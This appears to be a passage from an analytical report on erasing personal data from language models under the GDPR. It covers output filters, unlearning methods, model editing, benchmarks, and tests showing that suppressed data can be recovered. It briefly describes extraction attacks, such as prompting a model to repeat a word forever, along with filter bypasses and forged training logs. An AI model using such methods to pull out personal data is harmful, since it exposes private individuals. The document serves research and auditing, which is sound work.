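Hutson and colleagues compare filtering to whack-a-mole, because new forms of a disclosure keep getting past the filter. A filter for the woman's street and house number won't catch "the yellow house opposite the primary school". Her illness is harder to filter, since there are dozens of ways to describe a disease and its treatment. The output can also identify her without her name, by describing her as the patient in a certain village for whom the neighbours held a fundraiser. A classifier that caught all of these descriptions would block much of the model's output about the village.

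Developers sometimes block a method of extraction instead of the material itself. After researchers got training data out of ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a word forever, OpenAI stopped users from asking for endless repetition, as Ars Technica notes. That blocked one method, but others could still extract the text the model had memorised.

A filter also needs information about what it blocks. Hutson and colleagues give the example that a system can reliably filter out Spider-Man only if it can recognise him. To block the woman's address, the operator has to keep her name, her address or both, possibly for as long as the model runs. The operator can probably justify this, much as a mail-order firm can justify keeping a list of people who don't want its catalogue. But the list is a readable file of people who asked to be forgotten, and a thief could use it far more easily than the model's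 weights.

The operator could store a hash, a scrambled code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. The filter would then hash phrases in each draft and look for matches. This hides the list from a casual reader, but changing one character of the address changes the hash completely, so the filter would miss any spelling the operator hadn't anticipated. A thief could also hash the names in the phone book and see which ones match.

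A filter isn't part of the weights people download, so the developer of an openly published model can offer the woman almost no filtering, except on a chatbot it runs itself.

### Should suppression count as compliance?

The argument for accepting suppression is that it can prevent the harm, which in the woman's case is a stranger coming to her door. If a filter does prevent that, changing the weights as well would cost more and might add little to her safety. If nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a large model, requiring removal could mean scrapping the model, which Hutson and colleagues call extreme in most cases. Developers can also argue that search engines satisfy Article 17 by hiding links while keeping the data.

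The Hamburg Commissioner's 2024 view that model weights contain no personal data also supports blocking at the output. *Ghosts in the algorithm*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses that view alongside noyb's complaints and describes it as an approach that focuses on outputs.

The main objection is that Article 17 doesn't make erasure depend on harm, so the forum member who withdrew his consent doesn't have to prove any. Hutson and colleagues argue that stopping the processing of his data logically means that the data no longer affect how the model operates, which a filter can't achieve. They conclude that filters and refusal training reduce the risk of exposure but don't satisfy a right to erasure in the strict sense. Their conclusion depends on the weights holding the person's data, so it applies to a memorised address but not to a story that a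 model made up.

Suppression also leaves the person dependent on the operator. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days, rightly in that case, but it could just as easily drop the woman's entry when it redesigns its software. She might not find out until a stranger had her address. At the 2025 meeting that Gray and Smith summarised, at least one expert argued that people should care what a model stores, regardless of what it routinely outputs, because users can bypass filters.

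Hutson and colleagues think regulators might accept imperfect unlearning as a reasonable effort if the developer has used the best available methods and the model no longer predictably produces the person's data. If the model can still produce the person's exact home address afterwards, they expect regulators to find a breach. A developer that has only added a filter hasn't made a reasonable effort in this sense, because it hasn't tried to unlearn anything.

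Part of the disagreement is about what "unlearning" means. According to Gray and Smith, some researchers count suppression as a kind of unlearning, while others reserve the term for retraining and changes to the weights. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) take the narrower view in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. They limit unlearning to techniques that modify a model's parameters and say that guardrails (filters and similar controls) deserve separate discussion and evaluation.

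The narrower usage is better for anyone making a legal request, because a company that has only put someone's address on a blocklist should not say it has "unlearned" the address. But the definition, read literally, would also cover refusal training, which changes the parameters too.

Hutson and colleagues would use filters alongside stronger methods. A regulator could order a filter where full retraining would be disproportionate, but they want the order to state that the filter fulfils a duty to control outputs, not a duty to delete. They also suggest requiring the developer to document tests of the remaining risk. They recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters for everyday safety. The woman would then have a filter from the first day, and the developer would still have to deal with the weights.

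## Changing the weights: unlearning by fine-tuning and model editing

A developer that wants to do more than filter outputs can fine-tune its existing model or edit selected weights, and neither takes much compute. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the compute needed for the fine-tuning methods they tested as negligible compared with retraining.

### Running the training backwards

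Fine-tuning of this kind uses a forget set F, here the woman's 40 pages, and usually a retain set R of text whose effect the developer wants to keep. The loss L is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set by repeating the step

w ← w + η ∇L(F, w),

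where w stands for the weights, ∇L(F, w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Ordinary training subtracts the same kind of term. The step doesn't retrace the original training, because the weights have since absorbed a great many other pages.

The method's main problem arises because its loss has no upper limit. Even after the probability of the woman's street has dropped from one in a hundred to one in a billion, −log p can still rise. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier to show that the gradient stays large even on examples the model has already unlearned. Training therefore keeps changing weights that also encode grammar and everything else. The researchers found that the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

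The usual remedy is to add a penalty for damage to the retain set. The developer then minimises

−L(F, w) + λ L(R, w),

where a larger λ protects the retained text more strongly. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, found that methods with access to retained text did better than gradient ascent alone. Even so, one of those models answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that trailed off into "running running running".

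### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues propose a gentler objective, negative preference optimisation (NPO). It comes from a way of training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats each forget text as a worse answer with no better one beside it. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

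(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. This quantity falls as the text becomes less probable, but it can't go below zero.

Differentiating the NPO loss shows how the method slows down. Each text's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are the same. With β = 0.1, the value Shi and colleagues used, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less probable than before. A 100-token passage reaches that point when the probability of each token has fallen by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO can still cause collapse, so developers usually add a retain term to it too.

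A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *OpenUnlearning* and ranked SimNPO first, though they caution that their ranking procedure has limitations.

### Scrambling internal representations

Other methods work on what happens inside the model before it produces a word. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which picks one layer and minimises

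‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²,

averaged over forget texts x_F and retain texts x_R. Here h gives the current model's activations at that layer and h₀ the original model's. The vector u is a random direction chosen once, c sets its size, and α sets the strength of the protection. The first term drives the activations for any forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so later layers have little to work with. The second holds the activations for retained text where they were.

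Li and colleagues designed RMU to make models worse at whole subjects, such as the biology behind bioweapons. Removing information about one patient is harder, because the pages about her overlap with other text mainly in ordinary material about hospitals, streets and neighbours, which the developer wants to keep.

### The 40 pages as a forget set

If the developer chooses NPO with a retain term, it must first decide what text to put in the forget and retain sets. The 40 pages contain plenty that isn't about the woman, so an engineer might cut them down to the relevant passages or turn them into questions and answers. The forget set must cover more than her address. *ICCU* (2026) points out that forgetting a person means forgetting a set of linked facts, which for her include the illness, the fundraiser and perhaps her relatives. For the retain set, Maini and colleagues suggest text close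 in meaning to the forget set, which here could include stories about other fundraisers, posts by other patients, and pages about her town.

The program then goes through the forget set several times, five or ten in the benchmark experiments. Every weight can change unless the developer restricts which ones do, and nobody has to work out where the address is stored.

Suppose a user now types her name and asks where she lives. NPO has made her street a less likely answer, but it doesn't specify which answers should become more likely. The model may name another street, quite possibly a real one where somebody else lives. To avoid this, a developer can train the model to answer "I don't know" instead. That gives a tidier answer, but it is close to refusal training, and her address may still be the model's second most likely answer.

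The developer can also lower the probability of her pages too far. If the model gives them a much lower probability than pages it was not trained on, a statistical test can reveal that they were in its training data. Shi and colleagues give the example of a patient whose records have been unlearned from a diagnostic model. Proof that the patient's records were in the training data would link the patient to the disease. The developer should therefore aim for the probability that a model trained without her pages would give them, which is rarely the lowest possible.

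### Editing one fact

Model editing doesn't need a forget set. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022, after studying where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the correct answer, "Seattle". Then they restored its original activations piece by piece. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at recovering the correct answer.

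ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a kind of lookup table. The matrix receives a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. It returns Wk, the value, which carries information about that subject. To make an edit, the developer computes the key k* for the subject and searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then finds the matrix W′ that

minimises ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*,

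where K and V hold the keys and values for everything else the matrix stores. The subject gets its new value, and all the others change as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

with C = KKᵀ, which the developer estimates from a sample of ordinary text.

Say the woman lives at 12 Mill Lane. The developer supplies her name, the opening "lives at" and a new ending, such as "an address that is not public". The edit changes one matrix, which contains about 10 million of GPT-2 XL's weights. The model then completes the sentence with the new ending, and usually gives the same answer when the user rewords the prompt, because the key depends mainly on her name.

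MEMIT, published later in 2022 by largely the same group, makes many edits at once. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise that minimises the combined error on old and new associations, and it spreads the change over several layers. The group tested it with up to 10,000 edits.

### Asking the question the other way round

ROME's formula also shows what an edit leaves alone. For any other key k, the matrix's output changes by

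(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The fraction equals 1 for the woman's own key and is close to 0 for an unrelated one. The subject of "Who lives at 12 Mill Lane?" is the street, whose key has little in common with hers. The matrix returns almost the same value for the street's key as it did before the edit, so a model that could answer with her name still can. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these associations run in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits.

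The model may never have known the reverse answer. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences like "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. But 40 pages by different writers probably mention the street and the woman in both orders.

Related facts survive as well. A question about "the patient the village raised money for" produces a different key from the woman's name. A question about her illness that uses her name does produce the same key, but ROME chooses v* to disturb other facts about the subject as little as possible. This is useful for correcting an encyclopedia entry, but not for erasing a person's data. Also in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits often don't carry over to facts that follow from them. A model could tell a user that the woman's address is not public and still name the school across the road. As with a blocklist, the developer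 would have to anticipate every fact, and would need a separate edit for each one in each direction.

It is also doubtful whether an edit removes anything. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that knowing the layer where Meng's tracing locates a fact barely helps predict which layer is best to edit. If an edit can change an answer from a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, a changed answer is poor evidence that the old fact is gone, because the edit may just override it.

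### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers mostly test unlearning on a few standard benchmarks. For one of these, TOFU, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, used GPT-4 to write 20 question-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned models on the pairs. An unlearning method must make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, and with little compute they can train a comparison model on data that leaves out the authors to be forgotten.

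TOFU produces two scores. Model utility combines nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, using a harmonic mean so that one terrible result drags the whole score down. Forget quality starts from a ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer,

with an adjustment for length. A statistical test compares these ratios with the comparison model's. The score is the test's p-value, so a high score means that the test couldn't tell the two models apart. In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached even 0.05 when forgetting just two authors. For larger groups, some did better on forgetting, but the models became unusable.

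MUSE uses real text from BBC articles and the Harry Potter books. Shi and colleagues check whether the unlearned model still copies the text, answers questions about it, or shows signs of having trained on it. They also check three things developers care about: whether the model keeps its general ability, how well the unlearning method handles large forget sets, and how well it handles successive requests.

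Their results for NPO with a retain term on the news articles separate the newspaper's interests from the woman's. The scores measure overlap with the true text, out of 100:

| | Original model | After NPO | Retrained without the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the articles word for word | 58.4 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Answering questions about them | 63.9 | 54.6 | 33.1 |
| Answering questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

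The model almost stopped copying the articles but kept most of what it had learned from them. That might satisfy a newspaper that owns the wording, but it wouldn't satisfy someone whose address is in the article. The model's score on articles the developer wanted to keep also fell by about a quarter.

Newer methods do better on these tests. *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting of ten TOFU authors with strong utility, though on the Harry Potter task several older methods in its comparison still badly damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. High scores are also limited evidence of forgetting. *K-Bench* (2026) objects that the dominant benchmarks test only one output channel and count unlearning as successful when that channel stops leaking. Dorna and colleagues note that simply rewording the question can bring back supposedly forgotten answers.

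### When requests keep arriving

A company with millions of users will receive many erasure requests. The GDPR normally gives it a month to act on each, so it can't save them up for the next major model. If processing each request separately removed 3% of the model's remaining ability, 20 requests would remove about 46% (1 − 0.97^20). The company can instead collect requests and process them in rounds, as *ICCU* assumes. With monthly rounds and the same 3% loss per round, the model would still lose about 31% of its ability in a year (1 − 0.97^12).

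The actual damage per request may not stay constant. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025) compared successive requests with the same requests handled separately, at similar levels of forgetting. The successive requests did more damage, and the gap grew. Because requests overlap, a later one often targets material that the model has already partly forgotten, and the method unlearns it as aggressively as the first time.

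*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test, with 300 successive requests to forget invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. Some of its results for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, are below. Forget degree measures how closely the model after unlearning matches one that never saw the forgotten texts, where 1 is a perfect match. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

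| Method | Forget degree | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.59 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| PISCES (an editing method) | 0.00 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| FIT (their own method) | 0.73 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

FIT skips requests that repeat earlier ones, picks a gentler or harsher objective for each remaining request, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. It keeps nearly all of this model's general ability. On the larger Qwen3-14B, it preserved the MMLU score, but the GSM8K score fell by about ten points. PISCES's collapse shows that confining changes to a few weights does not always prevent damage, but ROME and MEMIT are different methods, so it does not establish how they would perform.

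*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the interference between requests by removing from each new update any component that would change how a layer responds to texts the model has already unlearned. After five TOFU requests on a small model, gradient ascent alone had cut utility from 0.60 to 0.16, but with this correction utility was still 0.46. The correction helped NPO less, raising its final utility from 0.50 to 0.53. However, each request can reserve up to 256 directions in a layer, and many layers in that model have only 2,048, so eight requests could in principle use them all.

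These results don't transfer well from one experiment to the next. The method proposed by Wuerkaixi and colleagues destroyed the model within five requests when Belieni and colleagues tested it, but in tests by Xu and colleagues the model still worked after 300 requests and kept almost all of its mathematics score. The models, data and tuning differed, and each team was also promoting its own method. A developer would have to test the method on its own model.

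Preserving more of a model's utility can also make it forget less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model trained with SimNPO lost 37% of its retained knowledge over four successive batches of news articles. An added term cut that loss to 3%, but the model then forgot less with each request.

A developer could avoid the chain of updates by going back to the original model each month and unlearning the data from all deletion requests so far at once. But it would then have to keep the data that people had asked it to delete. The forget set would also keep growing, and Shi and colleagues found that larger forget sets do more damage to the model.

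### No model to compare with

Fine-tuning and editing offer no proof that the result resembles a model that never saw the data. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define approximate unlearning by the condition

Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ ε,

where Dist measures the difference between the two models' outputs on the forget set and ε is a tolerance. To check this, a developer needs the retrained model, and if it had one it wouldn't need to unlearn. TOFU and MUSE get round the problem because their comparison models need only a short fine-tuning run. Even there, a high forget quality means only that one test found no difference.

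A developer can check a weaker condition, which Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, call behavioural suppression. It requires

P(sim(x, F) ≥ δ) ≤ ε,

meaning that an output x resembles the forget set F by more than a threshold δ with probability at most ε. Anyone who can run the model can estimate that by sampling. But Mandal and Gottwald, who work on image generators, stress that a model can satisfy the condition while its weights still encode the data, and in one of their own tests this seems to have happened. Certified methods do bound the difference from retraining, but they are generally too expensive for large language models. Belieni and colleagues warn against relying on their method alone for legal compliance.

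The missing proof matters more for some requests than for others. Under the Austrian authority's approach to erasure, the developer answering the woman's request doesn't need it if thorough attacks on the new weights fail to recover her address. The forum member objects to any continuing use of his posts, so a model that resembles one trained without them is much closer to what he is asking for, and these methods can't show that they produce one.

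### Correction instead of erasure

Editing looks better suited to correction than to erasure. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. ROME needs a person, a type of fact and the right answer, and a request for correction supplies all three. With an edit, OpenAI could at least attempt the correction it said it couldn't make to Max Schrems's date of birth, and the edit is meant to leave other information about him unchanged.

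It is also less of an objection here that the old fact survives. In a paper register, striking out a wrong date and writing the right one beside it is an ordinary way to correct an entry, even though Advocate General Medina doesn't accept striking out as erasure. The accuracy principle requires every reasonable step, and an edit that holds up under varied questioning might well be one. The developer would still have to test the reverse question and the facts that follow from the date, such as the person's age, because a model that gives the right birthday and the wrong age is only partly corrected. The developer would also have to check for damage to the model as corrections accumulated.

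Editing is less suited to Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, because ChatGPT probably made up the murder story and there may be no stored fact to replace. The developer could edit the model to state that he has no criminal record, but that would link his name to crime in the weights, where there may have been no link before.

A correction would not help the woman, because her address is accurate. ROME requires the developer to supply a new answer. A false address would make accurate data inaccurate and might send strangers to someone else's home. If the developer supplied "not public", the edit would be suppression carried out in the weights.

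## What tests find in a model after unlearning

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to unlearn the woman's 40 pages, and the model no longer gives her address, however often a tester asks. The address may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there while a later step in the computation keeps it out of the output. The tester would see the same answers in both cases.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion strictly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the final weights would not be predictably different had the other year been the true one. In symbols,

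I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers look for evidence against it. They read the model's inner layers or alter the model slightly, and check whether the answer comes back. If it does, the method had only hidden it. If it doesn't, the test may have been too weak.

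### Reading the inner layers

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read information from one layer's activations, without changing the main network. If the probe can identify the forgotten material, that layer still carries information about it.

Image classifiers give the clearest figures, because a researcher can make one forget a whole class of pictures. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. After unlearning with any of four methods, the network's accuracy on the forgotten class was about 0%, but a simple probe recovered 70% to 83% accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tracked both kinds of accuracy throughout unlearning. Output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy hardly changed.

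Some of that accuracy may come from training the probe on labelled pictures of the forgotten class. A network never trained on birds can still detect wings on aeroplanes, and a probe could use that ability to learn to recognise birds. A fair test therefore has to compare the unlearned network with one retrained without the class.

*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) includes that comparison in one of its measures. The researchers made ResNet-50, a larger network, forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection, and scored the information left in its later layers from 0 (the same as a retrained network) to 1 (the same as the original). Nine existing methods scored between 0.40 and 0.87, although eight of them had cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 6%. Their own method, which applies the forgetting objective at several layers instead of only the last, scored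 0.05. It scored 0.29 on a smaller dataset, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee of erasure.

The paper also counts it as a success that its network's internal representations had a similarity of only 39 out of 100 to the original's. But the network retrained without the data scored 86. A network can differ greatly from the original without resembling one that never saw the data, so low similarity to the original is poor evidence of deletion.

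For language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer with part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Across three benchmarks, including TOFU and MUSE, current methods mostly left the sensitive content in the layers and made the output stage insensitive to it. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the content. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations, although carefully worded prompts can still extract the information.

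*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested whether traces left inside a model have practical importance. It used questions that point to a forgotten subject without naming it, and checked whether the name appeared among the most likely words decoded from the later layers. A higher score on this test predicted that the model as a whole would recover its knowledge faster in further training, but not which items would return. Training a model to lower the score worked, but more knowledge then came back. A regulator that relied on one published score could therefore approve models that leak more.

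### Putting features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether the rest of a network can still use what it has supposedly forgotten. They took ViT-B/16, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet-21K collection, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and applied 12 methods to make it forget birds. They identified the features specific to birds with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Removing these features from the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and left the other classes almost unchanged.

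For each of these features, the restoration test replaces the unlearned model's value h with

h + α(h₀ − h),

where h₀ is the original model's value and α is 10. The remaining layers then run as usual. The table gives the accuracy on birds for some of the methods, with the best result from the three layers tested.

| Method | After unlearning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% |
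| SCRUB (moving away from the original model on forgotten data) | 6.0% | 100% |
| SSD (weakening selected weights) | 1.3% | 48.3% |
| EU-K (resetting layers) | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without the birds | 0% | 99.6% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress information without deleting it, and that resetting layers deletes it. The last row makes this conclusion harder to accept. They retrained from the ImageNet-21K model, which had already learned about birds, and they take the 99.6% as a sign that this earlier knowledge survived. That is plausible, but the test also inserts values from the original model and amplifies them tenfold. A high score may show only that the later layers respond to bird features when the test supplies them.

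The experiment shows that if a person's data was in the original training set, developers can't assume that rerunning only the later fine-tuning without that data will remove it from the model. Jang and colleagues leave individual records and language models to future work.

### Compressing the weights

Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, which is called quantisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, discovered that this routine step can undo unlearning. With N bits, each weight w in a group becomes

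Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If a model's largest weight is 200, rounding to 4 bits spaces the possible values 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. Rounding to 8 bits spaces them about 1.6 apart, so much smaller differences survive. Unlearning methods that protect a model's general ability change its weights very little, so rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits often gives the same numbers as rounding the original.

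On the news articles and Harry Potter books in MUSE, models unlearned with such methods kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After 4-bit compression they had 83%, while 8-bit compression made little difference. These are some of the scores for continuing the news articles word for word, out of 100:

| | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| After NPO with a retain term | 0.3 | 33.2 |
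| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 |

After compression, the unlearned model copied almost as much as the compressed original. This is unusually good evidence of suppression. Compression rounds the model's weights, which can't add a newspaper article to them, so the text must already have been there. The retrained model's copying score fell slightly after compression, so compression doesn't make a model copy more in general.

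Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With it, a model unlearned with NPO copied none of the Harry Potter text at either precision. But its score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 57 to 46, and it still answered questions about the books roughly as well as before. The remedy would therefore help a publisher trying to prevent copying more than it would help the woman.

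Compression is a particular risk if the developer publishes the model's weights. Someone who shrinks the model to fit on a laptop may unintentionally bring back a person's address that unlearning had suppressed. The developer should therefore test compressed versions too.

### Training on other data

Further training can also bring forgotten material back. The difficulty is to show that the training uncovered the material and didn't teach it again. Deeb and Roger solved this in 2024 by using facts that are independent of each other. They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated earthquake, so correct answers about the fifth group must come from what the weights still held. Their measure is

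recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the rate was again high with RMU but stayed below 35% with the other two methods. Those two may have removed nearly all the birthday information, since the questions were multiple choice with four options and guessing alone would produce a rate of at least 25%.

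Benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE also add their material by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for a real request. The woman's pages were in the original training data, so the 88% is the more relevant figure. But famous events appear on far more than 40 pages, so her address may be easier to remove.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect information that unlearning had hidden rather than removed. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the model. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. They warn that the test could miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model, so a low recovery rate doesn't guarantee that the facts were deleted.

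The extra training may not need to include any forgotten material. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that training on general web text restored a model's knowledge of biology, in most cases within 100 steps. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, found that with the methods it tested, related samples fully restored the forgotten knowledge but unrelated ones did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure. If that is right, a business that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer list, with entries of the form "X lives at Y", might make the woman's address easier to obtain even if the business has never heard of her.

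Newer methods resist recovery better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models whose outputs showed equal forgetting. Its method consistently allowed less knowledge to return, but some still did. *BLADE* (2026) used a language model to score leakage on the smallest TOFU task, and its new method scored 0.01, against 1.2 or more for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. BLADE's results still worsened when the researchers retrained its models on the forget set, though that test can't distinguish recovering a fact from learning it again.

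### Could the model have worked it out?

A developer can object that the model inferred a recovered fact from the remaining data rather than retaining it from the deleted pages. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fully unlearning one family relationship can mean unlearning more than ten facts from which a model could deduce it. Similarly, if a page about the woman's sister says that the two live next door, the model might work out the street from that page alone. The answer would still be personal data, but it would not show that unlearning had failed.

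To check whether the model inferred the street rather than retained it, researchers can give the same test to a control model trained without the forget set. If the control also produces the street, the model can infer it. If only the unlearned model does, the street probably survived in its weights. Zhang and colleagues had such a control for compression. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for databases of linked facts. It also cites earlier work on image models, in which further training on retained data revived the forgotten material in most unlearned models but not in models retrained without it. Inference therefore explains little of what came back in these experiments, except in the restoration test by Jang and colleagues,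 where the control recovered as fully as the unlearned models.

Without a control, a tester can partly test whether the model still holds someone's data by asking for details that nobody could infer, such as a phone number, and by checking whether the model assigns the real number a higher probability than invented ones. In the woman's case, the results would also help show whether the likelihood of obtaining her data is "insignificant", as the EDPB requires.

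### Membership inference as evidence

A regulator may want to know whether the developer still uses a particular record, regardless of what the model outputs about it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test for this, called membership inference, which estimates whether a record was in a model's training data. The test usually relies on models being more confident about examples they were trained on.

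Developers of unlearning methods often report that membership inference no longer detects the deleted records, but this has a serious weakness as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the test's false positive rate, the chance that it flags a record the model never used, for a large commercial model. Measuring that rate would require training the model repeatedly without the record, and outsiders don't know the rest of the training data. Testing on articles published after the model was trained doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in other ways, such as the dates and events they mention.

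Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that the tests also often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were never used. They imagine an auditor accusing a company in court and the company pointing to these errors to discredit the test. Many of the woman's 40 pages are copies or rewrites of one story. If a developer removes 39 and misses one, the test may flag all 40.

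Zhang and colleagues describe kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is to extract a long passage word for word, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. A publisher can also plant evidence in advance, for example by adding a random nine-digit number to each article. The tester then ranks the real number against all the numbers the publisher could have chosen, by how probable the model finds each. If there are N possible numbers, and the model never trained on the real one, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most

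k / N.

With a billion possible numbers, the chance of a number ranking first by luck is at most one in a billion. If the local newspaper had done this and its number still ranked first after unlearning, the developer could hardly claim to have removed the article. A middling rank would prove much less, because the model may never have memorised the number.

Even a perfect membership test would help the forum member more than the woman, because a model that no longer shows signs of having been trained on one page may have learned her address from another.

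### Why the final weights can't prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's final weights can't prove that the developer didn't use a particular record. Training adjusts the weights using the average of the changes calculated from a batch of examples. Two different batches can have almost the same average, so training with or without the record can produce the same weights.

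A developer could instead hand over a training log that lists the batches and the weights after each step. The regulator would repeat some of the steps and check that the results match within a small tolerance ε:

‖next weights in the log − weights recomputed from the listed batch‖ ≤ ε.

A dishonest developer could leave a model unchanged and claim to have retrained it without a particular record. The developer would take the log of the original training and replace each batch that contains the record with a similar batch that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, choosing replacement batches by random search, and got errors of around one in a million with batches of 1,000 images.

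Later work makes forging look less practical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the small differences between honest training runs repeated on different hardware. Existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful regulator would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that a random search has a vanishingly small chance of finding a suitable replacement, though someone might still construct one deliberately.

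A training log can be useful evidence of unlearning, but the weights alone still can't prove it. Thudi and colleagues want developers to show that they ran a suitable unlearning procedure, and suggest using verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check which data a program used. They add that a regulator could take on this checking on users' behalf.

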